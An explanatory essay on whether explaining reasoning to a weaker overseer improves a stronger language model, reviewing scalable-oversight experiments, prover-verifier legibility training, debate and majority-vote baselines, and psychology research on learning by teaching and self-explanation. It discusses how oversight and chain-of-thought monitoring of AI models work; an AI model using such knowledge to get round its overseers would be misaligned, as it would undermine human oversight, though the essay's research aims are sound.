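# Does explaining to a weaker overseer improve a stronger model's own reasoning?

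## What exactly is the question, and what would count as an answer?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research about supervising systems that may be better at a task than their overseers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe these as systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". The overseer is whoever judges the work and can reject or reward it, whether a person or a weaker AI model.

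The usual reason for wanting such an overseer is to catch errors. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so someone who could not have solved a problem may still notice a wrong step. Bowman and colleagues gave people a chat assistant that made frequent mistakes and exam questions beyond their knowledge. By questioning the assistant and discarding what looked unreliable, the participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The assistant did not change. This kind of evidence comes from experiments, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such an oversight protocol in production.

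This claim is sometimes paired with another, that having to explain oneself to somebody who knows less makes the explainer reason better, even if the listener never catches a mistake. The classroom version of this idea is called the protégé effect. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence that students work harder and learn more when they believe they are teaching. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?*, asked whether the same holds for language models. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, start from a similar intuition, that strong reasoning is "explainable in a way that others can reliably follow".

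If explaining to a weaker overseer improves a stronger model's reasoning, the overseer is useful even when it finds nothing wrong. Otherwise, it is only a filter, and writing for it takes effort without improving the reasoning. This claim is easy to confuse with a related one in *Confirmation bias* (2025), that a weaker system able to judge a stronger one accurately could supply feedback that improves it. That may well be true, but the improvement would then come from the judgement, which carries information about what is right, rather than from the explaining.

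### Three meanings of "improves"

A language model writes text one piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it, so only text that comes before an answer can change that answer. The model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as a form of working memory because, in the architecture behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written words at some point.

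In the most literal sense, explaining improves a model's reasoning if its answer gets better while it explains. For example, a model writing for a beginner might spell out a step it would otherwise have skipped, find an error in it, and correct it. This improvement doesn't carry over to later attempts, even at the same problem.

An answer can also be better because it was selected from several attempts. The simplest method is the majority vote, also called self-consistency, which goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness, and the most frequent answer is chosen. If five attempts give 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, the vote returns 12. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that many different routes lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead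 to different wrong ones. A listener can also make the selection. One method from Ning and colleagues scores each solution by how well a student model does on similar problems after reading it, and uses those scores to choose the answer. Both methods can only select a right answer the model has already produced, and neither improves any individual solution.

The most demanding sense of "improve" is that explaining would change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that later answers are better even when nobody asks for an explanation. The relevant kind of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and receives a score, and the training process adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Correctness-only training scores only the final answer.

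*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, illustrates two of these meanings. Training that rewarded right answers (and a fixed output format) changed a model's weights and raised its accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Selecting among the trained model's answers by majority vote then raised accuracy to 86.7%. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model* (2024) similarly distinguishes two ways computation can be used at answering time: changing what a model proposes and choosing among its proposals.

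All three meanings are about right answers, which are what most experiments measure, but a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school mathematics problems often came with invalid reasoning, and more often on harder problems. Legibility is distinct from both, and means how easily a weaker reader can follow the reasoning and tell whether it is correct. A model could become more legible but less accurate, or the reverse.

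### Where a gain can come from

If a model does better with a weaker overseer than without one, the difference combines four effects: the errors the overseer catches, the effect of explaining at all, the extra effect of the listener being weaker, and the performance lost by having to be clear, which partly offsets the other three.

An example with invented numbers shows how they combine. A model gets 100 problems under five conditions. In the last condition, the weaker listener becomes an overseer that can veto answers. It rejects 12 of the 30 wrong answers and 2 of the 70 right ones.

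| Condition (all numbers invented) | Answers let through | Right answers among them | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Explanation to nobody | 100 | 66 | 66% |
| Explanation to an equal | 100 | 67 | 67% |
| Explanation to a weaker listener | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Weaker listener may also reject | 86 | 68 | 79% |

The system's builder could truthfully report a rise from 60% to 79%, but 9 of those 19 points come from discarding answers. The model solves 70 problems with or without the veto, and the veto leaves the user with 2 fewer right answers. Another 7 points come from explaining to an equal, and 6 of those 7 appear even without a listener. The remaining 3 points come from the listener being weaker.

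The 3 is itself a net figure. Suppose that, compared with the run for an equal listener, 7 problems went from wrong to right and 4 went from right to wrong. If the model lost those 4 because it simplified something to suit its reader, they are the downside of being clear, and the full sum is 9 + 7 + 7 − 4 = 19. Research on self-correction similarly separates keeping right answers from repairing wrong ones, as *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) recounts. In practice, separating the gains from the losses takes repeated runs, because some problems will flip in each direction by chance.

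The split also depends on the order of the steps. An overseer who saw the answers without explanations might have caught 5 of the wrong ones instead of 12. Part of the 9 points would then be due to the explanation, which helped the overseer catch errors without making the model any better at avoiding them.

In real experiments, training models to be clearer has made them perform worse. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, the reasoning became more readable but performance fell slightly. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to convince a weaker one that its solutions were correct. It was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a shortfall they call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*,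 report its accuracy in that experiment as 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

Studies of people use different tests, so researchers compare their results by effect size, written g. This is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. If students who prepared to teach average 73 on an exam, the others average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is 0.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of the first group would beat the second group's average. An effect size is not a percentage of extra problems solved, and it can't be converted directly into the accuracy figures that researchers report for models.

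### The comparisons a good experiment needs

A language model does more computation when it writes more text, so a model that explains its answer uses more computation than one that answers straight away. If the model that explains does better, the cause could be the explaining or the extra computation. A fair comparison gives the model that doesn't explain the same amount of computation to use in another way, such as making several attempts and taking a majority vote.

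Research on debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own, shows why the choice of comparison matters. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reworks results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five copies 71.5%, and a plain vote over the five copies' first answers, before any had read another's, 74.7%. Debate beat a single run but did worse than the vote, which used less computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi concludes that a method should be credited with a gain only after comparison with a rival that used at least as much computation, and that the gain is ruled out if a rival that used no more did at least as well. The same rule applies to explanations.

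Later and larger comparisons found similar results. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 fairly small models and found that debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points wherever there was room to improve, but had no advantage over a vote among nine answers. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 settings with matched budgets. A gain of several points over a single answer is therefore weak evidence that the interaction between participants helped. Debaters are usually equals who have all seen the same question, though, so these results don't show that explaining to a weaker listener is useless.

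The conditions being compared must also have equal information about the right answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 review and revise its answers to multiple-choice questions about common sense. When they used the answer key to stop the revising as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to judge for itself whether an answer was right, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review.

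Some of the apparent skill in the first version comes from elimination. Someone guessing blindly among five options scores 20%, but if they can pick a second and a third option whenever the previous one was wrong, they score 60%. Flagging wrong answers is just as powerful with newer methods. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a small model went from 21% to 67% on a hard science test when the experimenters flagged its wrong answers, while a vote over ten answers, without any flags, reached 31%. An overseer who has the answer key and sends work back for another try reveals part of the key with every rejection, and any gain from that information does not come from explaining.

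To isolate the effect of the listener's weakness, an experiment must also test a listener as strong as the explainer. Many experiments omit this comparison. Lee and colleagues have a model write the first part of a solution and give it a "transfer reward" when another model continues from there and reaches the right answer. All the readers they tried were smaller than the writer, so their results can show that writing for a reader helps, but not that a wide capability gap between explainer and listener contributes. Ning and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues do include equal-strength listeners. Even then, a weaker listener is usually a different model too, which complicates the comparison. Ning and colleagues suspect that part of the benefit in one of their experiments came from the student making different kinds of mistakes from the teacher, which an equally strong model from another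 developer might also do.

If the claim is about the model's weights, the baseline has to be correctness-only training from the same starting point, on the same problems. Almost any sensible training on mathematics problems makes a model better at mathematics, so comparing the trained model with the starting model is weak evidence about the effect of explaining. In the main experiment by Lee and colleagues, the starting model got 71.0% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems right. Training with the transfer reward raised this to 77.0%, and correctness-only training raised it to 76.2%. The transfer reward's advantage over the proper baseline was therefore 0.8 points, or 2 points when each model answered by majority vote over 64 attempts.

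## Do people learn more when they teach someone who knows less?

Psychologists have tested learning by teaching since at least the 1970s. In a typical experiment, students read a short lesson on an unfamiliar topic, some of them explain it to someone, and everyone later takes the same test. The test measures how much each student has learned, so the nearest equivalent in a language model is a change to the weights. These experiments are weaker evidence about whether explaining helps someone solve the problem they are currently working on.

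*On the cognitive benefits of teaching* (Bargh and Schul, 1980) tested both preparing to teach and teaching while doing a task. In the first experiment, 42 undergraduates studied verbal material either to learn it themselves or to teach it to someone else, and those preparing to teach scored higher on a later memory test. In the second, 121 undergraduates did a verbal task and a problem-solving task while working alone, thinking aloud, or teaching the task to another person. The three groups did not reliably differ on either task. Teaching while solving is the closest human parallel here to a model that writes an explanation as it works, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the size that later studies report.

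### Preparing to teach and actually teaching

Fiorella (2023), in *Learning by Teaching*, divides teaching into preparing, explaining and interacting with the learner, and argues that each has its own benefits. To test preparation alone, researchers tell students that they will teach and then cancel the lesson. In a 2014 experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, 56 undergraduates had ten minutes to read an article comparing the film *The Charge of the Light Brigade* with the real Crimean War. Some expected a test. The others expected to teach the article to another student, but then heard that the student had not turned up and took the test too. Those who had expected to teach recalled 17% of the article's ideas, compared with 13% for the other group, an effect size of 0.56. (Many of these studies report Cohen's d, which is nearly the same as g.) Both groups had the same reading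 time and nobody could take notes, so longer study can't explain the difference.

A second experiment, with 44 students and a textbook passage about the brain, gave a weaker result. Students who expected to teach answered 44% of the questions correctly and the others 39%, a difference that could easily be chance. Expecting to teach seemed to help with the passage's main points (effect size 0.45, borderline significant) but made no difference on details.

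The benefit of preparation may also fade. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning by Teaching and Teaching Expectancy* (2013), a master's thesis, describes four experiments in which students studied a lesson on the Doppler effect, expecting either to teach it or to take a test, and some then recorded a video lecture. *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction* (Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues, 2021) reports figures from two experiments that Fiorella and Mayer published in 2013. On an immediate test, students who had only prepared to teach were ahead of the control group by 0.59, and those who had also taught were ahead by 0.82. On a delayed test, only those who had taught were still ahead, by 0.79. *Role of expectations and explanations in learning by teaching* (Fiorella and Mayer, 2014) again found that preparing helped in the short term, while preparing and then teaching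 led to the most long-term learning.

A larger project by Guerrero and Wiley found more benefit from preparation. According to Tech & Learning's *When Students Prepare to Teach, They Learn Better. Here's Why*, their two experiments included more than 400 students in total, and in both, preparing to teach significantly improved understanding even though nobody gave a lesson.

A meta-analysis combines many such studies into an average effect. Keiichi Kobayashi has published two on this subject. The first, *Learning by Preparing-to-Teach and Teaching*, covered 28 studies, and the second, Kobayashi (2024), covered 39. *Do students learn what they teach when generating teaching materials for others?* (Ribosa and Duran, 2022) pooled 62 comparisons from 23 articles in which students made teaching materials, such as texts or videos, for other people.

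| Comparison | Average effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing to teach, against just studying | 0.35 | *Learning by Preparing-to-Teach and Teaching* |
| Preparing and then teaching, against just studying | 0.56 | *Learning by Preparing-to-Teach and Teaching* |
| Teaching after expecting to, against just studying | 0.48 | Kobayashi (2024) |
| Teaching without having expected to, against just studying | −0.02 | Kobayashi (2024) |
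| Preparing and then teaching, against only preparing | 0.38 | Kobayashi (2024) |
| Making teaching materials, against any other activity | 0.17 | Ribosa and Duran |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.48 means that about 68% of the students who taught scored above the average of those who only studied. With an effect of 0.17, about 57% did.

Teaching had no average benefit when students had studied without expecting to teach. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.11, so any average effect is probably very small. Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, points out that Bargh and Schul's second group had no warning either. That may be why teaching didn't help them. Explaining seems to help only when people have studied with the listener in mind. But students who prepared and then taught did better than students who only prepared, so preparation doesn't account for the whole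 benefit.

The comparison matters as much here as it does for language models. Ribosa and Duran found a significant benefit over activities that nobody expected to help much, such as business as usual, but not over other good ways of studying.

### More effort

Teaching may simply make people try harder. The term "protégé effect" comes from experiments published in 2009 with Betty's Brain, a program in which a child teaches a cartoon character by drawing a map of causes and effects. The character answers questions by following the links in the map, so a wrong link leads to wrong answers.

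Sixty-two eighth-graders used the program to study how the body produces a fever. Some believed they were teaching the character. For the others, the character represented the child, and the map was a study aid. On the first day, everyone used the same software and only this story differed, but the children who were teaching spent nearly twice as long reading the lesson. They later did better on the harder test questions, and the benefit was clearest among children with low marks in science. By the second day, the maps of low-achieving children who taught produced correct answers to about 29% of the questions used for scoring, compared with 10% for low achievers in the other group. The researchers assigned half-classes rather than individual children to each version, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

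In their second experiment, with 24 fifth-graders, the children who taught put in more effort but showed no sign of learning more. All of them chose to revise their maps after a quiz, compared with 64% of the others. Among those who did revise, the teachers spent an average of 8.6 minutes on it and the others 2.5. On the final test the teachers scored 0.85 out of 2 per question and the others 0.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The session lasted about an hour, and the researchers hadn't expected it to produce a difference in learning. But *Teaching without learning*, a poster from Lund University about 94 Swedish pupils, also found no correlation between the protégé effect and scores on a knowledge test.

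Studies of motivation also have mixed results. One early experiment found that students who expected to teach face to face became more interested in the material than students who expected a test, but Kobayashi notes that several later studies failed to reproduce this. If teaching helps students mainly because they try harder, that gives little reason to expect a listener to help a language model. The closest a model comes to trying harder is doing more computation, and its developer can arrange that without giving it anyone to teach.

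### Reorganising and recalling

People who expect to teach may also organise the material differently. In the Crimean War experiment, the students who expected to teach grouped related ideas more when they wrote down what they remembered. They scored 0.81 on a measure of this grouping, where 1 means that their recall matched the article's own paragraphs perfectly, while the other students scored 0.67. But their writing was no more coherent from one sentence to the next than the other students' writing. They seem to have paid more attention to the article's structure without improving on it.

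Lachner and colleagues describe other experiments in which students who taught learned more the more they elaborated, for example by connecting the material to something they already knew. This is a correlation within the experiments, so it may arise partly because students who understood the lesson had more to add. When students worked with both an easy and a hard text, teaching was better than recalling the text only for the hard one, and only on questions that required them to apply what they had learned.

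Koh, Lee and Lim (2018), in *The learning benefits of teaching*, propose a simpler explanation. Somebody who teaches without notes has to recall the lesson, and recalling something is known to strengthen memory of it even when nobody is listening. After a lesson on the Doppler effect, they had one group of students teach it on video without notes, a second read a teaching script aloud on video, a third write down whatever they could remember, and a fourth do arithmetic.

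On a later comprehension test, students who taught without notes beat the arithmetic group by 0.84, and students who only wrote down what they remembered beat it by 0.91. The difference between these two groups was not significant. Both did clearly better than students who taught from a script, by 0.58 and 0.65 respectively. Teaching therefore helped much less when students didn't have to recall the material, and recalling it without teaching helped just as much as teaching without notes.

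That fits the recall account, but the script group is a poor test of what explaining adds. Lachner and colleagues object that reading a script aloud involves hardly any explaining. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, adds that the teachers had no real audience and that students in all four groups initially expected to teach, which may also have helped the recall group.

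Other evidence is also mixed. Ribosa and Duran found that students learned more from making teaching materials when they had no access to the original lesson, as the recall account predicts. But some experiments, including the one with the hard text, found teaching more effective than recall practice. *To Ask Better Questions, Teach* found that teaching improved students' ability to come up with research questions more than recall practice did. Recall is probably part of the benefit for people, and that part would not carry over to a language model answering a question, because its weights don't change while it writes.

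### Questions and an audience

A learner who asks questions can expose something the teacher hasn't understood. Kobayashi found that preparing to teach and then teaching someone face to face had an average effect size of 0.84 compared with only studying. For indirect teaching, such as recording a video or writing an explanation, the average was 0.48. The first average is based on only four comparisons, and these come from different experiments with different students and lessons.

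Questions can't be the whole reason for the difference. In a Japanese experiment that Kobayashi describes, students who explained a lesson face to face, with no questions from either side, still learned more than students who explained it on video. In another experiment, four- and five-year-olds who explained a puzzle's solution to their mothers did better on a new puzzle than children who explained it to themselves. Having a listener might have made them explain more carefully, or they might have learned something from the listener's reactions.

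Tutors also seem to benefit from watching the learner's later performance. Tutors who taught a pupil and then watched the pupil take a test understood the material better than tutors who spent that time teaching it again. A test result is clearer feedback than a nod or a puzzled look, which an inexperienced tutor may misread. But this benefit depends on feedback from the learner, so it isn't an effect of explaining alone.

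Some researchers think that simply feeling watched or heard by an audience is enough to improve learning. In a 2016 experiment on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, students who explained the lesson to an imaginary student on video later remembered more than students who studied it again (an effect size of 0.43), but students who wrote their explanation did not. The researchers suggested that the imaginary student feels more real on camera than on the page. Consistent with this, students explaining aloud used more words like "I" and "you" in several studies. However, the video and written groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment is only weak evidence that speaking is better. Ribosa and Duran give stronger evidence, since audiovisual and visual materials had considerably larger benefits than texts across their 62 comparisons.

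In one experiment, some primary-school children made a teaching video at home over a weekend, while others wrote a summary for themselves or reread the text. The video makers scored 0.71 higher than the rereaders, and the summary writers did not do significantly better than the rereaders. The video makers also enjoyed the task more, and this enjoyment statistically accounted for some of their advantage. Lachner and colleagues caution that making a video may have been fun because it was new.

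Explaining to a real listener can make people learn less. In two experiments that Lachner and colleagues review, students explained a worked example over a webcam to a real person who only listened. They did worse on later problems than students who had just studied the example, by 0.70 in the first experiment and 0.60 in the second. Explaining to an imaginary student neither helped nor hurt. Skin sweat measurements showed that a real listener made students more tense or excited, but this didn't account for how much they learned. The researchers didn't ask students how real the listener felt, so the idea that they did worse because the audience felt too real remains a guess.

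### Reworking knowledge and reciting it

Rod Roscoe and Michelene Chi, psychologists who reviewed research on students tutoring other students, offer a reason the benefits vary so much. They distinguish knowledge-telling, in which a tutor recites what the lesson said, from knowledge-building, in which a tutor reworks the material, draws new conclusions from it, connects it to other things and notices gaps in their own understanding.

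For example, a tutor might tell a pupil that an ambulance's siren drops in pitch as it drives past, and repeat the textbook's explanation. Another tutor might wonder what happens if the ambulance stands still and the listener moves. If they can't answer, they have found a gap in their understanding, and to close it they have to work out how movement changes the rate at which sound waves reach the ear. Both tutors' explanations could be equally correct and useful to the pupil, but only the second tutor is likely to learn much.

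According to Kobayashi, Roscoe and Chi concluded that tutors of all ages and in all subjects often just recite the material. One reason is that students seldom elaborate on material or check their own understanding unless prompted, and most experiments include no prompts. Another is that many tutors have only just learned the material and don't know enough to add anything. A recited explanation can also satisfy a listener who doesn't know what to ask. Reading from a script is an extreme case of reciting, and students who did this in an experiment by Koh and colleagues learned less than those who had to produce an explanation themselves.

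A pupil's questions can push the tutor to rework the material. In an experiment Roscoe and Chi published in 2008, students who tutored somebody in person about the human eye learned more than students who explained it on video. A third group, who explained the text to themselves, learned more than either. Lachner and colleagues report that this third group did more to rework the material and check their own understanding. But this group also explained while reading and was encouraged to keep going, whereas the tutors explained only afterwards.

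The timing of the teaching may itself matter. In two experiments by Lachner and colleagues, students taught either between two reading sessions or after both. Those who taught in between remembered more, apparently because explaining revealed gaps in their understanding before they had finished studying. They were no better at applying what they had learned.

### When teaching does nothing or does harm

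Results overall are less favourable than those of the best-known experiments. In two experiments on texts about everyday devices, neither expecting to teach nor teaching improved comprehension. A study of trainee teachers learning critical thinking also found no benefit. In another experiment, students who taught remembered less of a lecture (by 0.70) but understood it better (by 0.54) than students who restudied it.

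Seven of the studies that Lachner and colleagues list were unpublished at the time. Only two of these found any overall benefit from teaching, and in three, students who restudied the material did better on at least one measure than students who taught. Journals may therefore have been more willing to publish positive results. Ribosa and Duran looked for signs of this bias and found none, but they covered a somewhat different set of experiments.

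Results are especially weak when students have to learn how to do something. Teaching did not improve golf putting or basketball free throws. In one experiment with electrical circuits, students who taught a worked example became better at finding faults than students who only studied it, but three further experiments with the same materials and similar students did not reproduce this. Lachner and colleagues warn against concluding that teaching can't help with procedures, since many procedures also require understanding. Still, the reasoning that developers want from a language model is more like finding a fault in a circuit than remembering a passage about the Crimean War, and the evidence that teaching helps is weaker for finding faults.

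### Does it matter how little the listener knows?

Almost all these experiments compare having a listener with having none, rather than a weak listener with a strong one. Researchers typically tell students to imagine somebody with "no prior knowledge of the subject", and everyone who teaches gets the same instruction. None of the experiments in the review by Lachner and colleagues varied how much the listener knew. The average benefits therefore combine the effect of explaining with any extra effect of the listener's ignorance, and there is no way to separate them afterwards. The capability gap is also small in most cases, because the teacher has usually read only one short lesson that the listener hasn't.

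A weaker listener could plausibly help, because people often add details and connections when they explain something to somebody who knows less, and students who elaborate more tend to learn more. Kobayashi also cites evidence that people learn more from explaining when they know what their listener knows. In one experiment, pairs of students worked together remotely, and in some pairs one student could see how much the other had known beforehand. This information mainly affected learning in pairs whose members had started with unequal knowledge. But the researchers only varied what students knew about the gap and didn't vary its size.

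Two other findings suggest the opposite. In a study of secondary-school students learning about photosynthesis, teaching helped students who had little confidence in their ability at the subject but not those who were very confident. The researchers suggested that confident students saw themselves as teaching a less capable classmate and so put less effort into the exchange. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the confident students may instead have had less left to learn. In the Swedish study, the protégé effect was stronger among children who thought their computer character was more intelligent, with a correlation of 0.64. Thinking the character was intelligent may have made children work harder for it, but the influence may also have run the other way. The experimenters also tried two algorithms for the character and found no significant difference between them.

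The benefit of teaching also depends on how much the teacher knows. In the successful circuits experiment, teaching helped students who began with a poor grasp of the concepts to solve new kinds of problem, but made no difference to those who already understood them. In other experiments, students seem to have known too little to explain the text usefully, and teaching helped them no more than rereading or recalling it, and sometimes less. If both results hold up, people gain most from teaching material they partly understand.

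## Does explaining help when nobody is listening?

In the experiments on teaching, students nearly always had a listener, even if only an imaginary one. In research on self-explanation, people instead explain material to themselves while they study it or solve a problem, and then take a test. If explaining to oneself brings most of the benefit, having a weaker overseer listen adds little.

Michelene Chi and colleagues began this line of research in 1989 with eight college students learning physics. The students read a textbook, studied worked examples and solved problems, according to a follow-up report, *The Content of Self-Explanations*. Worked examples usually list the steps of a solution without the reasons, so a student who wants the reasons has to work them out. The eight students could say as much or as little as they liked about three examples. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves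 Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) reports that the four students who did better on the later problems averaged 82% and had given 15.3 explanations per example, while the other four averaged 46% and had given 2.8.

These students decided for themselves how much to explain, so the better ones may have had more to say. In the 1994 experiment, the researchers decided who would explain. Fourteen eighth-graders read 101 sentences about the human circulatory system and said what each one meant after reading it. At 22 points, the experimenter also asked them what a part of the system was for. Ten other students read the same text twice without prompts.

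Chi and colleagues counted a remark as a self-explanation only if it went beyond the text. The students read that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, and that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the rest of the body. One student concluded that the septum keeps the blood from getting mixed up, which the text had not stated. Chi and colleagues didn't count paraphrases or remarks about whether the student understood the text.

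The test ranged from questions about facts stated in a single sentence to questions that required a grasp of the whole system, such as why a snake bite on the ankle can kill quickly if the venom paralyses muscles. The students who explained improved by 32 percentage points between the first test and the last, and the others by 22. On the two hardest kinds of question, the students who explained gained 22.6 points and the others gained 12.5.

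The experiment doesn't rule out two other possible causes. The researchers had hoped a second reading would even out the study time, but the students who explained spent an average of 2 hours and 5 minutes on the text, while the others spent 1 hour and 6 minutes. The students who explained also had an audience, because the experimenter sat with them and asked what they meant when an explanation was vague, as a learner might ask a tutor.

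### How large the benefit is

A 2018 meta-analysis of self-explanation by Bisra and colleagues combined 69 effect sizes from 64 research reports, with 5,917 participants, and found an average effect size of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). If scores follow a bell curve, about 71% of the people prompted to explain scored above the average of those who weren't. Kobayashi's average for teaching, compared with just studying, was 0.48. The two averages come from different experiments, so the small difference between them means little, but nothing in them suggests that a listener adds much.

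The benefit varied with the kind of prompt and with what the comparison group did instead. The table gives some of the averages that Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists from the meta-analysis.

| Prompt or comparison | Average effect (g) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what a concept means | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explaining a part of the material | 0.68 | 12 |
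| Justifying one's own choice | 0.42 | 20 |
| Justifying someone else's choice | 0.43 | 8 |
| Explaining one's own planning or performance | 0.19 | 3 |
| Any prompt, against no extra explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
| Any prompt, against a ready-made explanation | 0.35 | 6 |
| Any prompt, against another study technique | 0.30 | 7 |

Bisra and colleagues call the fourth kind of prompt in their meta-analysis "justify for another", by which they mean giving reasons for somebody else's choice, not explaining to a listener. They left out experiments in which people explained to another person, so their results can't show whether a listener helps.

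Most of the differences between prompts could be due to chance. The clearest difference is that asking people what a concept means helped more than asking about their own planning or performance, which had no reliable benefit. An overseer who asks a model how it reached its answer is asking the second kind of question. But the low average for those questions is weak evidence because it comes from only three results, and the tests mostly measured knowledge of the material, which people may not mention when they describe their own planning.

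The choice of comparison group made a bigger difference. The average fell by about half when the other students received a ready-made explanation or used another study technique. Study time may matter too. The average was 0.72 when the students who explained took longer, and 0.41 when both groups took equally long. That difference was not statistically significant, but only five results came from groups with equal times, and 47 came from reports that didn't compare study times. The averages between 0.30 and 0.41 are more useful than the overall average for a comparison with language models, because extra computation is the obvious alternative explanation for any gain there.

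### Mathematics, and explaining one's own answers

Mathematics is closer to the problems researchers use to test language models. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin, 2017) combined 26 published experiments. On tests given the same day, prompts to explain improved students' ability to carry out procedures (effect size 0.28), their grasp of concepts (0.33) and their ability to adapt a procedure to a new kind of problem (0.46).

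Tests a week to a month later gave weaker results. The benefit for new kinds of problem was still 0.32, but the averages for procedures (0.13) and concepts (−0.05) could easily be due to chance. Only seven of the experiments took place in real classes, and their average benefits, 0.38 for procedures and 0.15 for concepts, were not statistically significant. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues suggest that people try harder to give a reasonable explanation when an experimenter supervises them in a laboratory. If so, one use of an overseer may be to make sure that the explaining happens at all.

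The benefit also shrank when students had another good way to learn. In one experiment, primary-school children learned to solve equations such as 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __, which many children get wrong because they read the equals sign as an instruction to add everything. Explaining why answers were right or wrong helped them more than solving the same problems without explaining, but their advantage over children who spent the extra time on more problems was limited to some parts of the test. In two other experiments, researchers first taught children what the equals sign means, and prompting them to explain then gave no further benefit. The lesson had apparently given them the insight they might otherwise have reached by explaining.

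Students in these experiments usually explain something they know to be correct, such as a worked example. A model explaining its own answer to an overseer has no guarantee that the answer is correct. In three experiments, participants learned procedures better by explaining correct material than by explaining their own reasoning before hearing whether it was right. In one of these, five-year-olds who explained correct solutions later solved far more problems than those who explained their own. The latter did no better than children who explained nothing, because their solutions were often wrong and they spent the time justifying mistakes.

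Explaining a wrong answer can help if the student knows it is wrong. In several experiments, students who explained both why right answers were right and why common wrong answers were wrong learned more than students who explained only right answers. In these experiments too, someone else had already marked the answers. Part of the benefit of self-explanation therefore seems to depend on knowing which answers are correct, and an overseer who knows less than the model may be unable to supply that information.

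### A mother who only listens

Rittle-Johnson, Saylor and Swygert (2007) point out in *Learning from explaining* that in nearly all self-explanation experiments somebody hears the explanations, usually the experimenter. They therefore ran the experiment with mothers mentioned earlier, which compared explaining to oneself with explaining to a person who only listens.

The participants were 54 children aged four and five. Each child saw a row of six toy bugs that followed a pattern in both colour and type, such as a green grasshopper followed by two blue spiders, and chose the bug that should come next. After each of six problems, the experimenter gave the correct answer. One group then explained to their mothers how to find it, another group explained it to themselves, and a third repeated the answer aloud. The children who explained to themselves spoke into a tape recorder while the experimenter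 turned away. Mothers were told not to help, and the researchers excluded three children whose mothers did.

The children then solved two problems of the same kind and two new ones in which the missing bug was in the middle of the row. The table shows how often they got both the colour and the type right.

| Group | Familiar problems | New kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the answer | 42% | 19% |
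| Explained to themselves | 72% | 39% |
| Explained to their mothers | 75% | 64% |

On familiar problems, explaining helped and the listener made no difference. On the new kind of problem, children who explained to their mothers beat those who explained to themselves by 0.70. This is the best evidence among these experiments that a silent listener adds to the benefit of explaining, but each group had only 18 children and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042).

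The mothers were in the room in all three groups, sitting behind the children with magazines, so their presence alone can't account for the result. Mothers who were listening moved into view and took over from the experimenter in encouraging the child, which may have made the task more enjoyable or important. Children whose mothers listened referred to the whole pattern in 61% of their explanations, compared with 43% for children who explained to themselves, but this difference could be due to chance.

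A mother also knows more about patterns than a four-year-old does. The experiment is therefore evidence for explaining to somebody, but not for choosing a listener who knows less. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues leave open whether such a listener would help more.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

Saying one's thoughts aloud seems to have a different effect from explaining them. Psychologists often study how people solve problems by asking them to think aloud, which only works if the talking doesn't change the thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, argue that it usually doesn't, as long as people concentrate on the task and don't try to make themselves understood.

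Someone multiplying 24 by 36 while thinking aloud might mutter "carry the 2", then "one forty-four", then "seven twenty", which is hard for anyone else to follow. To explain the calculation, they would have to put these fragments in order, say what each number refers to and check that the result makes sense to somebody else: 24 times 6 is 144 and 24 times 30 is 720, which makes 864. Ericsson and Simon argue that people who have to do this also tend to choose more orderly and rigorous methods, because those are easier to communicate. This is probably the most direct account in psychology of how a listener could improve reasoning, and it would apply even if the listener never spoke.

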